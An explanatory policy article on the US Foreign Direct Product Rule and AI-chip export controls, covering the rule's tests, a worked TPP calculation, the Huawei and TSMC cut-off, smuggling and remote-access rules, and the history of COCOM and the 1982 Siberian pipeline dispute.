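# The Foreign Direct Product Rule: US control of foreign-made chips without allied agreement

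## How the rule reaches chips made outside the United States

The Foreign Direct Product Rule is a US regulation that applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad by non-American companies, because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. The first version dates from 1959, and for about sixty years the rule governed mostly military and satellite goods and caused little controversy. That changed in 2020, when the US government used a new version to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker, TSMC. Since October 2022, US controls on the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence have relied on further versions of the rule.

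Export controls work through licences, which are government permissions to send a particular good to a particular buyer. Where the law requires a licence, shipping without one is an offence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for most goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List assigns a code to each kind of controlled good, and its Entity List names foreign companies and bodies to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence.

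US export controls would not normally cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to, say, a Chinese buyer, because no American takes part in the sale and nothing crosses a US border. Countries mostly make law for their own territory and their own nationals, so a US regulation that governs such a sale is extraterritorial, meaning that it applies one country's law to what foreigners do elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States dealt with foreign suppliers through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM, 1949–1994), in which it and its allies agreed what not to sell to communist countries. The Foreign Direct Product Rule needs no such agreement. The main dispute about the rule is whether it makes the allies' consent unnecessary, or whether controls last only when the other supplier countries share them.

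### The three tests

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the goods over which the agency claims authority. The list includes everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology or software. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers this last group. The rule has about a dozen versions, and a BIS table summarizes the scope of each by input, output, and destination or end user.

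The input test concerns what went into making a good, and a good can meet it in two ways. The first is for someone to produce the good directly with specified US technology (technical know-how) or software, as when an engineer lays out a chip with a US design program. The second is for the good to come from a plant that is itself the product of such technology or software, or that has one "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. In the versions of the rule written for chips, this equipment can come from a foreign factory, as long as it is the direct product of US-origin technology or software. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, runs every wafer through a long series of machines, and a single qualifying machine among them brings the line's output within the input test.

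The output test is based on what the good is, usually identified by its code on the Commerce Control List. Some versions of the rule have no output test. The remaining test is based on where the good is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it, depending on the version.

A good that meets every test in a version of the rule becomes "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. This gives BIS authority over the good, but separate provisions determine which sales need a licence. For AI chips, the two steps now produce very different results.

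### Why a chip with no US parts can still be covered

BIS also controls foreign-made goods through the de minimis rule, which applies when controlled US content exceeds a set share of a good's value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a handful of embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. If a $1 million foreign machine contains $200,000 of controlled US parts, or 20% of its value, the rule covers it when it is sent to Iran but not when it is sent to China. For a few sensitive categories, any controlled US content brings the good under US controls.

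The Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply to a chip regardless of its US content. A Taiwanese chip with no US content falls below any de minimis threshold, but the rule can still cover it if it was made with US machines. Manufacturers usually get under a de minimis threshold by changing parts suppliers, but that does not take a chip outside this rule. The manufacturer would have to replace its chipmaking tools and software with alternatives that do not derive from the listed US technology.

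### How the versions widened

The 1959 rule was narrow in every respect. Its descendant remains in the regulation as the national security version. It covers a foreign good only if the US technology used to make it is sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient, the good itself is under national security controls, and its destination is on a list of countries that includes China and Russia.

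The table sets this beside the versions that matter for chips, in their current wording.

| Version | What went into the good | What the good is | Where or to whom it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security (from 1959) | US technology or software that requires a written assurance | Goods under national security controls | Listed countries |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (2020) | A broad range of electronics, computing and telecoms technology or software | Anything | Huawei and its listed affiliates, anywhere |
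| Entity List, footnote 4 (2022) | Much the same range, plus encryption | Anything | Other listed Chinese entities, anywhere |
| Advanced computing (October 2022) | Much the same range | Chips above a performance threshold, and products containing them | Originally China, now anywhere |
| Supercomputer (October 2022) | Much the same range | Anything | A supercomputer in China or Macau |

The 2020 Entity List version made the largest single change by dropping the output test. It also widened the input test to include some of the lightly controlled technology on the control list. But it limits the rule by end user, applying only where the seller has "knowledge" that a company marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List is a party to the deal, or that the good will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. Even so, the rule covers a wide range of goods. BIS brought an enforcement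 action against Seagate, a disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, for selling drives to Huawei. The drives were not on the control list, but their disks had been coated by machines in Singapore that were the direct product of controlled US technology.

Until early 2022, the versions of the rule were split between a general prohibition and a footnote to the Entity List. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) collected them in one section, 15 CFR 734.9, in the part of the regulations that defines which goods US export law covers.

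BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) expanded that section in October. The footnote 4 version applied the Huawei design to more companies, which Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes as Chinese entities allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. The other two versions loosened the end-user test. The supercomputer version covers any good made with the listed inputs, whoever the buyer is, if the seller knows that it will help to design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau. The advanced-computing version brought back an output test, so it covers only powerful chips and the products that contain them, but it applied to a whole country instead of a list of companies.

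### The advanced-computing version as it now stands

Paragraph (h) of section 734.9 applies only to goods that meet both its product scope and its destination scope. The product scope combines the input and output tests. A good meets the input test if it is the direct product of technology or software under any of 27 codes on the control list. It also meets that test if it comes from a plant outside the United States and the plant, or a major component of it, is the direct product of US-origin technology or software under the same codes. To meet the output test, the good must be an advanced chip (code 3A090), a computer or assembly containing one (4A090), one of several related products in other categories, or the technology for developing or producing the chips and computers.

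The destination scope requires "knowledge" that the good is "destined to any location worldwide", or will go into some other listed product destined to any location worldwide. Since every seller knows that a chip is going somewhere, this test no longer excludes anything. (A further clause covers chip-production technology developed by companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

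The scope was narrower in 2022, when it covered China. BIS made it worldwide in January 2025 through the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which was meant to set up global licensing for AI chips. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that licensing scheme, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. However, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the worldwide scope of paragraph (h) survived the rescission. BIS therefore keeps authority over covered chips anywhere in the world, and can decide which countries' purchases need a licence without amending the Foreign Direct Product Rule again.

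What makes a chip "advanced" is a number. The present thresholds go back to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the chip entry in full. The number is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

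MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it in the formula prevents a designer from making a chip look slow by quoting only its speed for large numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

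A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS equates this to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A smaller chip also qualifies if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with modern non-planar transistors. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers some chips that fall short of these figures. Neither category covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

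### A worked example

Suppose that a Taiwanese company designs an AI chip for data centres and a Taiwanese foundry makes it. The chip has no US parts. Some of the foundry's etching and testing machines are US products, built with technology on BIS's list. The logic die measures 600 square millimetres, and the datasheet gives these peak speeds:

- 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits
- 450 trillion at 16 bits
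- 2,000 trillion at 8 bits "with sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero

BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, so the last figure is excluded. At 8 bits, 1,000 trillion operations are 500 MacTOPS, so TPP is 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000. At 16 bits, it is 2 × 225 × 16 = 7,200. BIS uses the higher value, 8,000, which is two-thirds above the threshold of 4,800.

Cutting the design into four separate chips of 150 square millimetres would not help. Each would have a TPP of only 2,000, but its density would be 2,000 ÷ 150 = 13.3, more than twice the 5.92 threshold for smaller chips. Slowing the original chip down to a TPP of 3,200 would help a little, because its density would fall to 5.3, moving it into the lower category.

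The foundry cannot rely on a customer's word alone, because when it exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. The foundry can rebut this presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or in some cases by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. At an assumed 100 million transistors per square millimetre, this chip has about 60 billion.

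The chip meets the input test because of the foundry's machines, the output test because of its total processing performance, and the destination test wherever it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has authority over the chip before anyone has named a buyer, and the buyer matters only for the licence.

If the buyer is in China, the foundry needs a licence and should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy in January for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Applications for those chips now get a case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. Shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. Sending the chip through the United States would not make this sale possible either, because the exporter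 must certify that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers, and it has shipped them nothing.

If the buyer is a German company with German owners, the chip is equally subject to US authority, but the foundry can normally ship it without a licence. The text of the regulations has settled this only since November 2026. As late as June that year, eCFR's *Regional stability* still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce.

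If the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the foundry needs a licence for a sale to Germany that would otherwise not require one, even though the chip will never leave Germany. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023 and, after questions from exporters, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still applied.

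BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese parent. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so the foundry could supply an American firm's data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one to supply a Malaysian firm's.

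## The case that US chokepoints are enough: Huawei and TSMC

A US regulation can bring a Taiwanese chip under US law, but BIS has no police powers in Taiwan. Anyone who thinks the United States can manage without its allies' agreement has to explain why a company like TSMC would obey. The usual explanation is the chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform, so whoever controls it can cut others off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the United States holds many chokepoints in technology and finance, and they call the result an "underground empire". *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what COCOM's history means for controls on China, describes their view and disputes it.

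### Why foreign companies would obey

The argument starts from chipmakers' reliance on US machines and software. Three US companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the five that hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. The three leading vendors of chip design software are also American, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. Chris McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that making chips without US technology is impossible, and that no country except China is trying to do it.

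A foundry will therefore give up even a very large Chinese customer to keep its supply of US machines, spare parts and software, because without them it can no longer make advanced chips for anybody. This reasoning assumes that the foundry has nowhere else to buy them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff questioned that assumption when the Huawei rule came out, asking in *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* what would stop foundries from replacing US equipment wherever it had foreign competitors.

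Acting alone is also faster. BIS can put a rule into force the day it issues it, as it did in May 2020. An agreement among governments takes months or years, and in a body that works by consensus one member can block it. In 2023, Thea Kendler, then a senior BIS official, gave this as a reason for acting alone. In a speech covered by Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023), she complained that the international regimes "can be slow" because they need unanimity, and that Russia sits in several of them, including COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

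The argument also assumes that the target cannot replace what it has lost before the control has achieved its purpose. Supporters state this premise less often, but McGuire defends it. He estimates that a Chinese factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometre generation, which first went on sale in 2004. (The industry labels generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) He also cites the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, who thinks China is 10 to 15 years from matching them.

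### Doing without agreement, or getting it later

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to treat allies. McGuire would apply the rule to companies in every country, then exempt any ally that adopted fully equivalent controls. If an ally refused, the US control would stay in place, so his plan doesn't depend on allied consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who became head of BIS in 2025, has also shown little interest in consensus. In March of that year, he told staff he wanted to engage less with the Wassenaar Arrangement and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025).

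Several officials who have run these controls claimed less for them. Alan Estevez headed BIS when it issued the October 2022 rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools. Three weeks later, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), an event at the Center for a New American Security, he called the US action a "down payment" and said he expected allies to follow. He wanted a deal before Dutch and Japanese companies could develop equivalents of the listed US tools, which had no foreign competition at the time. Despite her impatience, Kendler thought coordinated controls were the best way to keep technology from dangerous buyers, because they stop suppliers elsewhere from filling the gap.

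Cordell Hull (2023), who was running BIS when it wrote the Huawei rule, testified that the United States could no longer expect to shut its adversaries out by controlling a wide range of goods alone. He favoured joint controls where possible and unilateral ones otherwise. All three see a chokepoint as a reason to move first, but still expect to need the allies afterwards.

### How Huawei lost its chipmaker

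BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. That stopped sales of US goods, and of foreign goods with enough US content, but chips made in Taiwan usually had too little to be covered. Huawei designed its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and TSMC made them. They included the Kirin processors in its best phones, the chips in its 5G base stations, and its Ascend AI chips. Huawei responded to the US pressure with urgent orders, which Counterpoint Research says raised its share of TSMC's business to about 10–15% in 2019. A Nikkei report, relayed by SiliconANGLE (2020), put the share at 15–20%. By either estimate, after a year of US sanctions Huawei was one of TSMC's biggest customers, probably second only to Apple.

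US officials eventually noticed that almost all chip factories contain critical US tools, according to Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it*. On 15 May 2020, BIS rewrote the Foreign Direct Product Rule to take advantage of this. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the new version covered chip designs that Huawei produced with listed US software, and chips that a foreign factory made to Huawei's designs on equipment derived from listed US technology. The new rule took effect immediately, but chips already in production could ship until 14 September.

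The May version did not cover chips that Huawei had no part in designing, so a Taiwanese company could still sell Huawei a standard chip from its catalogue. BIS closed this loophole on 17 August by dropping the requirement that the design be Huawei's.

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after 15 May, the day of the first rule, without waiting for the August rule. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Cut Off Supply to Huawei In September* gives 14 September as the last day for shipping wafers, and Caixin's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020) reports that the company's president confirmed in October that shipments had stopped on 15 September. The Taiwanese government had passed no law against the sales. TSMC could also afford to comply. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that in the quarter when TSMC began refusing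 Huawei's new orders, its revenue rose by 28.9% and its profit by 81% from a year earlier, although it was still filling old Huawei orders.

Huawei had stockpiled chips, so the damage took a few months to show. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that the brand could buy components again. Huawei's revenue then fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its consumer business, which is mostly phones, shrank by half. Part of the decline came from losing Honor's sales, but Huawei probably wouldn't have sold Honor without the chip shortage.

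This is about as clear as evidence for the chokepoint argument could be. The earlier Entity List entry alone had not stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. The new rule stopped new orders the same day, without requiring any allied government to act.

### Taiwan and South Korea after October 2022

The October 2022 controls were a harder test because they covered a whole country's purchases of advanced chips. CNAS (2023) described them as a gamble taken "without the support of any other country". That is fair as a description of formal policy, since no ally had matching controls ready, but in practice the countries that make most of the chips went along. A day after the announcement, Taiwan's government publicly signalled that its chip companies would follow the US rules.

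South Korea's companies had more to lose, because Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory-chip factories in China that need a steady supply of tools. One major Korean firm called the controls "painful". But both companies followed the US rules, even though no South Korean law required them to. They obtained permission from BIS to keep receiving certain controlled equipment at specific Chinese sites that had passed a national security review, and BIS extended the arrangement in October 2023.

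In December 2024, BIS issued two rules that expanded the Foreign Direct Product Rule and restricted new technologies, including high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*). South Korean companies make most of this memory. In May 2025, two senior Democrats in Congress were still asking BIS to extend its coordination beyond Japan and the Netherlands to South Korea and Taiwan.

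So the companies complied for years before there was any shared policy. But the Korean case suggests that BIS got compliance partly by being accommodating. It gave Samsung and SK Hynix a way to keep their Chinese factories running, and it never found out whether they would have complied as readily if that had meant losing those factories.

### Huawei's recovery

In 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip surprised the US government's export control experts, according to the NZ Herald. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the chip on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei before the cut-off and had a 5-nanometre one on the way. In 2023 Huawei was therefore still a generation behind its plans for 2020, but it was selling premium phones again with a processor made in China.

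Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 peak. In the third quarter of 2026, its phone shipments grew while the Chinese market shrank by 15.4%, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026), which reports preliminary data from the research firm IDC. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the company "adapted and roared back, arguably stronger", having had to develop its own chips and operating system.

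Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, also said in the autumn of 2026 that the company's Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That claim is not proof of parity, because Nvidia has hardly been competing there.

US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Washington approved sales of the older H200, but none had arrived by April 2026. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, attributes this at least partly to resistance from Beijing.

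Defenders of the controls judge them by what Huawei can make. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind an Nvidia chip from 2022. Based on the two companies' published plans, McGuire expects an even wider gap, with Huawei's best chip 4% as powerful as Nvidia's by the end of 2027.

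The difference in volume is larger still. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that puts 2026 output at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, or roughly 1–2% as many.

Cost and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) help explain why. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass costs money and adds a chance of a defect. A wafer costs the same to process however few of its chips work, so a low yield leaves fewer usable chips and makes each one more expensive. McGuire expects yields to be very low if China tries to go beyond 7 nanometres this way.

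Chinese engineers describe the same shortage. FDD (2026), testimony to Congress from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quotes speakers at a January 2026 meeting in Beijing. Tencent's chief scientist called production capacity the main bottleneck. A leading Alibaba researcher gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's top AI company within five years.

Both sides have a point. A 7-nanometre chip is good enough for a phone, which needs only one, but training AI models takes huge numbers of the best chips available, so losing access to TSMC still hurts Huawei's AI work. The controls failed to put Huawei out of business, which some people in 2020 had expected them to do, but they have been much more effective at limiting its supply of computing power.

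The recovery also gives a reason to doubt that US chokepoints are enough. SMIC's most advanced factory is cut off from US technology, but McGuire reports that it has kept running with tools and maintenance from allied countries.

### Two ways around the rule

In September 2020, a month after BIS extended the Huawei rule, the disk-drive maker Seagate announced that it would keep doing business with Huawei. The other two companies that could make such drives had stopped, so Seagate became Huawei's sole supplier and signed a long-term agreement with it. By September 2021 it had shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. BIS (2023) imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, the largest of its kind in the agency's history, and estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. BIS also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it, keeping the power to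 activate it if Seagate broke the settlement.

The case partly supports the argument about costs. Two of the three suppliers obeyed without being punished, and the third ended up worse off than if it had obeyed. But BIS did not act against the third supplier until April 2023, even though that company had announced its intentions publicly and has a US arm in California. A small trading firm in Asia that kept quiet about its sales would have much less to fear.

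TSMC's leak is more troubling, because TSMC was trying to comply. On 11 October 2024 it discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei. It stopped shipments to that customer and told the US and Taiwanese authorities, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei denied the allegations. TSMC said that it had not itself supplied Huawei since September 2020. That may well be true, but the Huawei version of the rule depends on what the seller knows, and an intermediary can keep the seller from knowing that the chips are for Huawei.

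BIS responded in January 2025 with the presumption about advanced logic chips that foundries now have to rebut. Feith warned in June 2026 that Chinese firms might still have a way to order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

Smuggling of finished chips is a bigger problem by quantity. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is wide, but even the low end is a lot of chips. A chokepoint at the factory gives BIS much more leverage over TSMC and Nvidia than over someone who buys servers third-hand in Malaysia.

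### The November 2026 rule

BIS's latest unilateral step, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is aimed at these gaps. It adds a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. It also leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption about advanced chips when the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to a licence requirement for those chips.

The most ambitious part deals with renting computing power. A Chinese company can use a chip over the internet in another country's data centre instead of smuggling it into China, and until November BIS had no control in force that was written for this. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison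 Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is 1,500 of the 8,000-point chips from the earlier worked example, which is small for an AI data centre. BIS adds linked data centres together, so operators cannot get under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in, say, Thailand buys chips and starts renting them to a Chinese company two years later, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

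BIS did all this without waiting for other governments, or even for public comments, which it is accepting until January 2027. Supporters of unilateral action can point to that speed. But the rule contains a threat that BIS did not need in the Huawei rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

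In 2020 BIS could rely on TSMC's fear of losing access to US chipmaking machines. It has no similar leverage over a foreign customs service that lets servers through, so it is threatening that country's government instead. The rule is only a few weeks old, and it is too early to tell whether the threat will get BIS the inspections and company checks that it cannot carry out itself.

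## The case for allied agreement: how COCOM worked and where it broke down

The case for allied agreement starts with enforcement, because BIS cannot carry out inspections abroad. If each supplier country controls its exports under its own law, its own officials enforce the control, and no company has to choose which of two governments to obey. The United States and its allies ran such a system, COCOM, for 44 years, and supporters and critics of a new one both cite its record.

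### A gentlemen's agreement in Paris

COCOM had no treaty. Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), a report for Congress, traces it to 1949, when British and French officials, worried by Soviet progress on an atomic bomb, began negotiating a list of goods that West European countries would not sell to the East. US officials were happy to let them lead because they thought this would make an agreement more likely. By January 1950, nine governments had agreed on common lists and set up a committee to maintain them. The committee eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

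The committee met in Paris and kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and goods with both civilian and military uses. Any change to a list needed every member's consent. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders.

A French company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Moscow therefore applied to the French government. For the most sensitive goods, the government had to ask the committee for an exception, and any member could veto the request. The United States' partners noticed that it requested more exceptions than any other member and also cast the most vetoes. A rule against undercutting also stopped one member from licensing a sale that another had refused.

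The members kept all this secret. Washington revealed COCOM's existence only in 1953, and nobody ever published the lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing members' national lists. Secrecy let European governments join without a political fight at home and made Soviet retaliation less likely. But the committee had no means of enforcing its decisions, and according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, a high-level meeting in 1983 was still discussing its shortage of staff, space and equipment.

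### Why the allies took part

The allies faced a common military threat, and the Soviet atomic bomb and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 briefly united them behind a very broad embargo. COCOM also let each government know what the others were refusing to sell, which it could not have learned alone. A country could then turn down an order with less worry that its neighbour would secretly take it.

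Members also gave up fairly little trade by refusing exports to the Soviet bloc. Trade with the bloc never exceeded 10% of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, points out that Stalin helped keep that share low. He kept the Soviet bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for rebuilding Europe, and did not want open trade with the West.

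American aid also gave allies a reason to cooperate. The Battle Act of 1951 made it official US policy to give no military, economic or financial assistance to any country that did not embargo such goods. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, argues that COCOM's early lists mostly reflected American interests because Europe and Japan depended on US aid. In a 1953 report, however, the US government described the system as resting on "mutual accord and voluntary action".

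Both accounts are partly true. Britain and France had their own reasons for wanting controls and began negotiating before the Battle Act existed. But a government that stayed out would have risked its American aid while still rebuilding after the war. COCOM's agreement was therefore never purely voluntary, and the allies became harder to persuade as they recovered. By the mid-1950s the European members had pressed the committee into lifting controls on a number of goods.

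### What COCOM slowed and what got through

Nobody knows how much COCOM held the Soviet Union back. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later used documents from a former KGB engineer to estimate that the lead in microelectronics was 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It blamed the drop on Soviet acquisition of Western technology.

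These estimates give very different leads for the 1970s, and they don't separate the effect of the controls from the weakness of Soviet industry. Philip Hanson, who wrote what Lind and Mastanduno call the authoritative study of the subject, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

A lot of Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite COCOM. By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand officers working to steal foreign technology, a hundred of them in Tokyo. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations accounted for about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

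The members also approved exports of restricted technology themselves. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let a US company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

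Soviet industry often could not make good use of the foreign technology it got. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put those quotas at risk. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet economic system did more damage than COCOM. If so, the same controls would have less effect on China, whose companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology.

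The worst known leak came from two companies in member countries. In 1981 a Soviet importer, working through KGB agents and trading firms, asked Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, for computer-controlled milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of COCOM's rules. The French government later said the French machines were only "slightly above" the limits. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, helped calibrate the Toshiba machines. They went to a Leningrad shipyard, and Soviet submarines became much harder for NATO to track.

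The sale became public in 1987. By one estimate, developing new ways to track the submarines would cost $8 billion. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000. Investigations also revealed that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell sensitive equipment to the Soviets. Few NATO governments were enforcing their own controls properly.

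The US Congress responded in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring both firms, along with Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba Corporation, from US government contracts. Lawmakers had to weaken the sanctions because the US military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The law also allowed the US government to punish foreign companies for future breaches of COCOM's rules.

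COCOM could add a product to its lists only if every member agreed. Bown sees a danger that harsher US penalties for breaches gave allies more reason to block new listings. The Soviet Union collapsed before it became clear whether they would.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The closest precedent for the Foreign Direct Product Rule is a dispute in the early 1980s over a 3,000-mile gas pipeline that the Soviet Union was building from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply its compressor stations, including Creusot-Loire in France, Nuovo Pignone in Italy, John Brown in Britain and AEG-Kanis in West Germany. All of them relied on rotors patented by the US company General Electric.

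The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would make its allies dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow billions of dollars in hard currency. West European governments wanted the gas to buy less oil from OPEC, and the equipment orders for their struggling steel and machinery industries. They didn't regard the equipment as a matter for COCOM. In December 1981 France approved the sale of an electronic control system for the pipeline and declined to refer the sale to COCOM, saying the system was not strategic.

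In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Reagan held Moscow partly responsible and banned US sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union from 30 December. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping $175 million worth of rotors and other parts, but foreign suppliers could fill the gaps. Japan let Komatsu complete a sale of pipe-laying machines similar to the embargoed Caterpillar ones, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence from General Electric to make the rotors.

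On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of US companies, partly to stop Alsthom. According to the European Community's formal protest (1982), the new regulation covered foreign equipment derived directly from US technical data, and equipment from plants based on such data. A chip can now meet the Foreign Direct Product Rule's input test in much the same two ways. The 1982 regulation applied if an American had licensed the data or was receiving royalties for it, no matter when the data had left the United States.

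The Community objected on several grounds:

- A state may regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do. These were European companies acting in Europe.
- A company has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated and has its registered office. American shareholders do not make it American.
- Goods and technology have no nationality, so a US-designed rotor does not carry US law with it.
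- Washington had issued the ban as a foreign policy measure, so it could not claim to be protecting its own security.
- The ban disrupted contracts that had been free of US restrictions when the companies signed them, and offered no compensation. Earlier US embargoes on Iran and on grain for the Soviet Union had let existing contracts go ahead.

The Community also noted that US law barred American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. It warned that European firms would question the value of technological links with American companies if Washington could cancel their contracts at any time.

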